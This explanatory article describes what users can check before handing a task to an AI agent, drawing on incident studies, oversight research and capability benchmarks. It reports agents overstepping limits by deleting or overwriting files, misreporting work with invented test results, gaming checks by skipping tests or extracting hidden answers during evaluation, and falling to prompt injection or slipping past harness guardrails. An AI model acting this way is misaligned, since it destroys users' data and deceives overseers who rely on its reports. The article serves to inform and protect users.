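# What to Check Before Handing a Task to an AI Agent

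## What does a person hand over when they delegate a task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. For example, it can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. Programmers took up agents first, with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and software is still the main use. At the beginning of 2026, ordinary computer users began letting agents manage their calendars and work in their files, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026.

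The handover is the moment when a user gives an agent a task and lets it begin. A handover check is anything the user verifies or sets up before the agent begins. What is worth checking depends on what the agent does after that.

### From a request to a file operation

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a folder itself. The software around it, called the harness, does that using tools. A tool is anything the agent can operate, such as a browser, an email account, a payment service or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts fit together when an agent runs on someone's own machine. A small household request can illustrate this.

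Suppose a person types "tidy up my Downloads folder". The harness combines the request with its own standing instructions, a description of each tool and perhaps a file of preferences that the person wrote months ago. Together these form the context, which is all the information the model has when it acts. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to use it on. In this case, the call is a request to list the folder. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, and adds the result (four hundred file names, say) to the context. The model uses the updated context to produce its next call. It may open a few files whose names are unhelpful, create subfolders for invoices and photographs, then write a single shell command that moves two hundred files at once. Each result is added to the context, and this cycle, which engineers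 call the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

Recorded sessions look much like this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. The agents usually began by reading and searching before they changed files, and more than 45% of their tool calls were shell commands. In *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent traffic, one request led to an average of around eight steps and 11 tool calls. Most of those steps responded to the result of an earlier call rather than to a new message from the person.

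The tidying can easily go wrong. By default, the standard Unix command for moving a file replaces any file of the same name at the destination without warning. If the agent uses it to move two different scans, both called receipt.pdf, into the invoices folder, only the second survives, and the agent may still report a tidy folder in its closing message.

### Access, discretion and information

The person in this example typed five words and handed over a good deal, most obviously access. A local agent operates with the user's own privileges, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so a request about one folder does not by itself confine the agent to that folder. Permission here means what the agent can technically read, change, send, spend or delete, or what the harness's rules allow it to do. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. Tidying Downloads requires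 reading and moving files in one folder, but not access to the email account, and arguably not permission to delete files.

A harness can limit an agent to less than the user's full access in several ways. It can apply rules to its own built-in tools, such as refusing to edit files outside the project, and it can filter shell commands by their wording. A stronger barrier is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, though files inside it remain exposed. The harness can also show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow one action while the agent works. Auto-approval is a setting that lets actions run without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a sandbox is safe but someone has to configure it for each new capability, while the option that switches off every prompt, whose name in Claude Code begins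 with "dangerously", is unsafe in most situations.

Less visibly, the person also let the agent decide how to do the task. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that this is unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified language. An instruction to "tidy" files does not specify whether to sort them by date or by project, or whether an installer from 2023 is clutter. Spelling out every such choice could take as much work as moving the files by hand.

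The agent could ask for clarification, but estimates of how often it does so differ. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a much larger sample of the company's own traffic and found more frequent questions, with over twice as many on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Even so, a person can't count on the agent to ask when the instructions run out.

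Discretion makes overreach possible. Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task, whether or not permissions allowed it. Deleting the old installer would be overreach if the person only wanted files sorted, and the harness might not block it because the agent had access to the file. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. How much discretion is tolerable depends on task fit, meaning how well a task matches what the agent can do reliably and what the person can verify. A wrongly sorted photograph is easy to spot, but a missing receipt may go unnoticed until the tax return is due.

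The person also supplies the information the agent acts on, much of it without reading it first. The agent's only information about a particular folder is what the context contains. If the sole copy of a thesis is in a subfolder called "old", and nothing in the context shows that it is important, the agent has no reason to treat it with care. Context integrity means that the context is complete, current and free of instructions from outsiders.

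That condition can fail in the middle of a task. Long sessions outgrow the model's context window, so harnesses shorten them. This process, called compaction, can remove earlier instructions. If a person began with "leave the tax folder alone," that instruction may be gone by the time the agent has worked through several hundred file names. Zhong and colleagues found cases of this among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and note that a better model alone cannot fix it.

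Another risk is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text planted in a document or other material and takes it as an instruction. A Downloads folder is full of documents that strangers wrote, and a person who points an agent at it lets all of them add text to the agent's context.

### Four points at which a person can step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they keep agents under control, and sorted the answers into four kinds of work. "A priori control" means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task; one developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. "Co-planning" means agreeing with the agent on goals and method, often by having it draft a plan or by splitting a large job into small ones. "Real-time monitoring" means watching the run and intervening.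 "Post hoc review" means inspecting and correcting the result. For the Downloads folder, a user might forbid deletion, agree on a list of subfolders with the agent, watch the commands as they run, and look through the folder at the end.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the neat sequence partly reflects their questions. Still, Salerno and colleagues later studied a sample drawn mostly from other countries and firms, and found that practitioners set limits in advance, followed execution and reviewed afterwards.

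The focus here is on the checks made at handover, which cover the limits and the plan. One reason is the developers' experience with later checks. They rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never sought out the agent's reasoning as it worked. When they caught a mistake partway through, correcting it was hard. One said that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the practical remedy was to stop, rewrite the prompt and start over. They discussed review most, but it was slow because they had not written the code themselves and had to go through it again after every fix. Review also comes too late for anything the agent has already sent, or deleted without a backup.

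*SWE-chat* offers a hint that users already treat the plan as a natural place to intervene. Claude Code makes a specific tool call to leave its planning mode and start work. Baumann and colleagues found that this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last one in 14.7% of the turns that users cut short. Those users had read the plan, or enough of it, and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

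Limits set in advance are still unreliable. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, several developers felt they had little control over an agent no matter how they configured it, and one heavy user had left the settings at their defaults.

### How long agents run, and who approves what they do

Most turns are short. In Anthropic's figures for late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Baumann and colleagues, using data from January to September 2026, put the median at about 20 seconds and found that nine in ten turns ended within 90 seconds. A short turn can still do harm, because 20 seconds is enough time for one shell command to move or delete everything in a folder. An agent has deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

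The long turns are rarer and have been getting longer. Anthropic looked at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, and saw it rise from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before slipping back somewhat. The *SWE-chat* figure is 55 minutes. One in a thousand is less exotic than it sounds. At roughly 13 prompts a session, which is what the *SWE-chat* totals work out to, a thousand turns is about 80 sessions, or a month's work for someone who runs three or four a day. (That assumes long turns fall evenly across users, which they surely don't.)

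People are also handing over bigger jobs. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual Codex users whom OpenAI sampled had made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work, though a model produced those estimates and OpenAI calls them directional. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running agents in parallel, which is more than a person could watch.

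Users have also come to approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The default then was to ask about each action, so some of the rise may just be people getting round to changing a setting. Experienced users still paid attention, but they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. They interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers.

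More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either done that or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The company was arguing for a new default, partly on the grounds that people approve prompts by reflex, and it made the change in August. New sessions on most of its individual and team plans now begin in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action, and the user sees a question only if the classifier does not approve the action. For those users, the handover is the last point at which they routinely apply their own judgement.

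A person can't realistically rely on reading everything an agent produces afterwards. By August 2026, interactive agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

An AI company's own staff are an extreme case, and some evidence from other firms points the other way. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. That is a steep drop for one month, and some of it may be due to who answered the survey.

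Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used data from the corporate-card company Ramp to study when businesses use AI. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern is good evidence that employees start most of this use, but much weaker evidence that they supervise it, because the data would look the same if an employee started an agent and then spent an hour in a meeting instead of watching it.

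## What goes wrong after the handover?

Most public knowledge of how agents go wrong comes from users who found a problem and posted about it. Two studies examine such posts in detail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for a wider class of problems, where an agent did the job in a way its user did not expect, whether or not it damaged anything.

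### Lost, overwritten and leaked files

Of the 290 file reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers store code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code appears most often (97 reports), followed by Codex (61), but nobody can tell from these counts which is safer without knowing how many people use each product. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

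They counted 158 of the 290 reports, a little over half, as incidents, meaning that someone confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack a system through its agent. The remaining 83 were weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated effect. The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits together, and each percentage leaves out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

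Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, at 44% of cases against 39%. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, cut files to zero bytes or filled them with made-up data. The lost receipt in the Downloads example would count as overwriting. An overwritten file can be harder to spot than a deleted one, because a file with the right name is still in the right place. The other 17% of cases were leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys.

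In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the user had started the agent. It affected system files in 15% of cases, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Many programs keep their settings elsewhere, so agents often have a legitimate reason to leave the folder, and a rule confining them to it would block some ordinary work.

In 40% of reports, users permanently lost some or all of their files, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% of users recovered their files with substantial effort, for instance from backups, and 31% did so easily. These figures probably overstate how often file accidents end badly, because someone who can undo the damage with one command has less reason to report it. Examples of permanent loss include personal data with no backup and work not yet committed to version control (a system that keeps earlier versions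 of files). In those cases, the user could have checked for a copy before the agent started.

### Causes that overlap

Zhong and colleagues analysed the causes in all 290 reports and could assign several to each. The harness was a contributing cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review of approval requests in 105, an average of about 1.7 of these causes per report. For example, if a model chose a destructive command, a filter failed to recognise it as dangerous, and auto-approval let it run, the accident would count under all three.

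The model's most common fault, in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. Sometimes it pursued the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive. In 50 reports, it understood the job but did more than the job required. One agent searched a user's entire home directory for a file that belonged to the project. In 27 reports, it used tools clumsily. One agent trying to delete a file named "~" erased the user's home directory, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the directory.

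In 56 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction from the user. Agents ignored instructions that were still in their context in 38 reports and lost instructions through compaction in 28, with some reports counted in both figures. A user who types "never delete anything" is therefore making a request that the harness may not enforce.

Prompt injection appears in only 21 of the 290 reports, so most of these problems happened without anyone planting instructions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* also counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security software for AI systems and so has a stake in the subject. Injection may be more common than the reports suggest, because the victim of a quiet theft may never discover it.

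A harness guardrail failed in 147 reports. The most common gap, in 77 reports, was that rules on the harness's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands. An agent blocked from opening a file with the built-in reader could still print it in the shell. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports, since many different commands can delete a file. Sandboxes contributed to the failure in 41, either by blocking legitimate work or by leaving files inside them exposed.

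Another problem, found in 130 reports, was a fixed policy that did not suit the task. Some policies allowed the agent to change anything in the project. Others hindered the work until the user turned them off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of a project.

The harness count is probably too high to compare harm fairly, because the 290 reports include 83 weaknesses that had hurt nobody, and most of the collection comes from GitHub, where developers report software faults. The totals therefore don't show that harnesses do more harm than models.

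The user count of 105 leaves out much of what a person could check at handover. It includes 80 reports in which the user had turned on auto-approval and 31 in which an approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do, both of which concern how people approve actions. Zhong and colleagues had no user category for someone who started an agent without a backup or connected an account that the task did not need.

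### When the agent finishes the job the wrong way

An agent can fail the person who delegated a task without damaging any files. Mittal and colleagues define a delegation failure as a case where an agent acting for someone departs from that person's expectations of how to carry out the task. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

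The researchers used posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or language models. They read posts until they had 120 that described failures, and drafted categories from those. They then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and checked its suggestions by hand. The final list had 23 categories in seven groups.

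A second automated pass over the whole collection found 6,623 failures described in 4,367 posts. The researchers had set this classifier to avoid false alarms. When they compared it with human judgements on 95 posts, about 95% of the labels it assigned were right, but it missed about a third of those it should have assigned. The table gives each group's share of the 6,623 failures, with an example from users' accounts.

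| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | An agent handles 50 items with 50 separate model calls when a simple lookup would do |
| Adherence | 26.8% | A user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent reports updating 15 files but has left one unchanged |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | A user asks for advice on a document and the agent starts rewriting it |
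| Social norms | 6.8% | An agent gives wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | An agent reveals customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | An agent told to make failing tests pass marks them to be skipped |

The most common kind of failure, at 15.4% of the total, is an agent that keeps running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Such a run usually wastes time and usage fees rather than losing data, and a user can cap both in advance. One survey participant who had dealt with runaway work now sets explicit limits on time and the number of attempts.

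Overreach falls mainly under the category of autonomy boundaries. Work outside the agreed task made up 7.5% of failures, and consequential or hard-to-reverse steps taken without asking made up 4.2%. Unnecessary requests for permission, which are in the same category, made up only 1.2%. At least among people who post on Reddit, agents asking too little seems to be a more common complaint than agents asking too much.

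Over the 18 months, adherence failures, such as ignoring an explicit instruction, fell from 31% to 21% of each month's total. The share of termination and resource failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average, though much less steadily. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and users responded by delegating larger tasks, in which an agent could waste more time and money. That would fit the growth in long runs and bigger requests that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

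However, these are shares of reported failures, so if complaints about disobedience became rarer and nothing else changed, every other group's share would rise. Users may also have stopped posting about familiar annoyances.

### What users notice and remember

To find out how users experience these failures, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. Nearly all used agents heavily. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. They also rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice, on five-point scales. This produced 365 sets of ratings, with 14 to 17 for each category.

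Participants rated bypassing a security control (4.2 out of 5) and exposing private information (4.1) as clearly more serious than the other failures. They rated an agent misdescribing its own tools at 1.8 and asking unnecessary questions at 1.9.

Across the 23 categories, people tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was -0.61, where 0 would mean no consistent relationship and -1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Failures that were both severe and hard to notice included security bypasses, risky steps taken without asking and false reports of finished work.

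The survey measured what people expected to notice, but nobody tested whether they would catch these failures in a real run. The two ratings may not be independent, since a participant might reasonably call a failure serious because it could go undiscovered for weeks. Still, if people's expectations are roughly right, watching an agent is a weak defence against the failures users most want to prevent.

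The true share of unnoticed damage could be much larger than the share in the file reports. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. But users can't report harm they have missed, and the cases that users never noticed reached the study through security researchers.

In 68% of the file reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps that did not exist. A closing message that mentions no problems is therefore poor evidence that the files are intact.

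People also have trouble remembering agent failures without examples. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered just 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, each category had at least one participant who recognised it from experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had encountered it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted.

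How often participants recalled a failure unaided was almost unrelated to how many later recognised it (a rank correlation of -0.06), and so was how often people complained about it on Reddit (0.03). The recall result is partly due to the question, which asked participants for one personal experience each. They probably chose something memorable, and had no opportunity to list everything that had gone wrong. Even so, someone who prepares for a new task by recalling past problems is likely to miss many others, and a written list would help.

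Even with prompts, the survey can't show how common the hidden failures are. Only 5 of 17 participants said they'd had an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 said an agent had exposed information. Those failures may be rare, or people may have missed them. In general, more participants had experienced the categories of failure that they rated as easier to notice.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than people who merely found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues think experience gives people practical fixes, which makes the problem less alarming. Another possible explanation is that users who had a really bad experience gave up on agents, so they weren't in a study of frequent users.

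Changing the instructions was the most common remedy participants proposed for future tasks, at 36% of all remedies. People who had experienced a failure leaned towards better instructions and more checking by hand, while those imagining one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. The preference for changing instructions is slightly worrying, given the 56 file reports in which agents failed to follow them. Those reports leave out the instructions that worked, so they can't show how reliable instructions usually are, but they are a reason to back up an important instruction with a technical limit where one is available.

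### How common are these failures?

Neither study gives the probability that a task will go wrong. Mittal and colleagues found failures in about 2.7% of their Reddit posts, but many of those posts were not about a completed task, and people rarely write up a run in which nothing went wrong. The 290 file reports also have no matching count of uneventful runs. Estimating a failure rate would require records of a representative set of runs and checks for damage that users missed.

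The Loss of Control Observatory keeps the broadest continuing count of incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting trouble or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it was doing. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents scoring 5 or more between October 2025 and March 2026.

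Most of these cases, 516 of them, scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. That score could mean that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was doubtful. One incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

The monthly incident count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, almost a fivefold increase. Over the same months, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. This suggests that more complaining about AI does not fully explain the increase. It does not show that each run became riskier, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared incidents with the volume of posts and did not measure agent use. Agent use was also growing quickly, and a fivefold rise in use with no change in risk could produce the same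 increase.

Later counts suggest that incidents have fluctuated rather than risen steadily. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) put the Observatory's July 2026 count at more than 300, almost twice the June figure. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, gives the same numbers. But the Observatory's researchers had already counted 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If their method has not changed, July was roughly a return to that level after a much lower count in June.

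The number of incidents recorded for 2026 had passed 1,600 by the time Eastern Eye (2026) published its report. The Observatory considers this an underestimate, because an incident can be counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of the people who posted were software developers.

AI companies' own records can include cases that users never post. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, so the list partly reflects which company discloses most.

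The agent both overreached and acted deceptively in 25 of the 44 cases, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. It never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, but warns that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

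All these collections lean towards programming, which matters most for people who use agents for other things. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about using agents for research, writing and administrative work, but the ones they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. Zhong and colleagues studied only files. Someone about to connect an agent to an email or bank account will find much less evidence about what tends to go wrong there.

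## Is this a task the agent can do well?

Tests that count both successes and failures give users a better idea of how likely an agent is to succeed than incident reports, at least for jobs that resemble the test. Users can't work out that likelihood from incident reports alone. To judge a job of their own, they need to know whether the agent has done this kind of work reliably, whether they can describe a good result, whether they could recognize a wrong one, and whether the job depends on something the agent doesn't know.

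Tidying a Downloads folder suits an agent in some ways but not in others. Agents are good at moving files, but the goal is vague, a missing file is hard to spot, and only the user knows which of three versions of a CV went to an employer.

Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* gives office workers a similar list. It recommends handing over work that follows the same pattern each time, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a task is too urgent for anyone to review the result, Microsoft advises people to consider doing it themselves. It also says a person should give final approval however well the agent performs, a rule about responsibility that older professions share. Its suggestion to ask Copilot whether it suits the task is less convincing, because Microsoft gives no evidence that Copilot can predict its own mistakes.

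### What current agents can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real projects that freelancers had done for pay. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, which is close to what a person hiring help would want to know. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison.

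Anyone who judges agents by a failed attempt in 2025 should therefore try again. But even the best agent fell short on nearly six in ten projects, and choosing a different leading model could halve the chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of task an agent can handle. Researchers time skilled people on each task, have the agent attempt the same tasks several times, and fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures difficulty by how long a person would take, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

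The best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes when Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

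A 50% horizon means that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is far too often for most tasks a person would want to hand over without checking the result. Agents reach higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours, and it would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

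Few people would accept an 80% success rate from an accountant preparing tax returns. Extending GPT-5's curve to 95% success suggests that it reaches that rate only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, though this estimate is uncertain. METR does not publish the task length for 99% success because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

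The 50% is an average over different tasks, so the agent's chances on any one of them may be much better or worse. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A user's own record with an agent on one kind of job can therefore be more informative than the agent's time horizon. If an agent has failed three times at merging the same two address books, a fourth attempt is probably a waste of money.

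Time horizon estimates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the normal spread between people, could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should therefore make the agent more reliable on each piece, but cutting those into three-minute pieces may gain little.

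### Why real work is harder than the tests

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR warns that most paid work is messier, and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives some idea of the difference, using OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is much lower than a horizon of a working week would suggest, even though the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Success also varied by the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the software that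 runs a finished model), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR horizons, but the direction of the difference agrees with METR's own warnings.

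OpenAI had sounded more positive in September, when it reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts can be right, because an agent may complete a three-day task and still fail at more than half of the ordinary tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

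### Stating the goal and checking the result

This unevenness comes partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. The method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

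METR's November update included some tasks of that second sort. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same difficulty affects ordinary requests. Reconciling a bank statement has a right answer, but planning a family holiday depends on preferences that nobody has written down. Before the agent starts, a user can find out which sort of task they have by trying to write down what would make them reject the result. If they can't, they can still ask for options or a first draft, but they shouldn't let the agent book anything.

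Even when a goal is easy to check, an agent may pass the check without doing the job. METR (2026) saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

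An agent told to make a household accounts spreadsheet balance might add a correcting entry instead of finding the missing invoice. The user would learn more by comparing the total with the bank's figure than by checking that the spreadsheet balances.

Some results pass every mechanical check and are still poor. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A report can have the right headings, length and number of citations but miss the point of the question. A user who doesn't know the subject may not notice, so it is safer to delegate work when the user knows enough to recognise a bad answer.

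### Knowledge the agent lacks

The people METR times on its tasks are skilled but new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that someone who already knows the work would often be faster. This suggests checking a task by asking whether a competent stranger could do it with the same instructions and files. If the stranger would have to ask which supplier to avoid, the agent needs that information too.

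An agent may guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often the model guessed instead of saying it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though not all the models ran at the same effort setting.

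These percentages are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 20 and the second on 4%, the first gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about one. The second model leaves the user far fewer false statements to catch, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

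The test covers recall of facts, which an agent can often look up. But a model that guesses readily could still cause trouble when filling in a form. A user can easily check for this by giving the agent a form that asks for something it can't know, such as the date of a tetanus jab, and seeing whether it leaves the space blank.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A job with many steps gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

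*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

But the formula treats every mistake as final, and agents can notice and fix some of theirs. When a command fails, the agent usually sees an error message and can try something else. If it fixed half its mistakes, the share of 50-step jobs it finishes correctly would rise from 61% to about 78%. If it fixed nine in ten, the share would be 95%.

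An agent can fix only the errors it notices, and overwriting the receipt in the Downloads example produced no warning. Some errors can be noticed but not undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. An agent can also try to fix an error and fail, like the one that apologised 64 times and kept going.

The steps aren't independent either. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it completes about 90% of 50-step jobs, rather than the 61% it would complete if errors were independent. GPT-5's record of always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on others looks more like this than like independent errors. In such cases, users can protect themselves mainly by making sure the agent has understood the job before it starts.

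An agent can make some mistakes and still do a job well enough. If it sorts 200 photographs with 99% accuracy, about two end up in the wrong folder, and most people could live with that. The steps to worry about are those where a mistake would go unnoticed or couldn't be undone. In a long file-tidying job, these may be only the deletions and the moves that could overwrite something.

### What people choose to hand over

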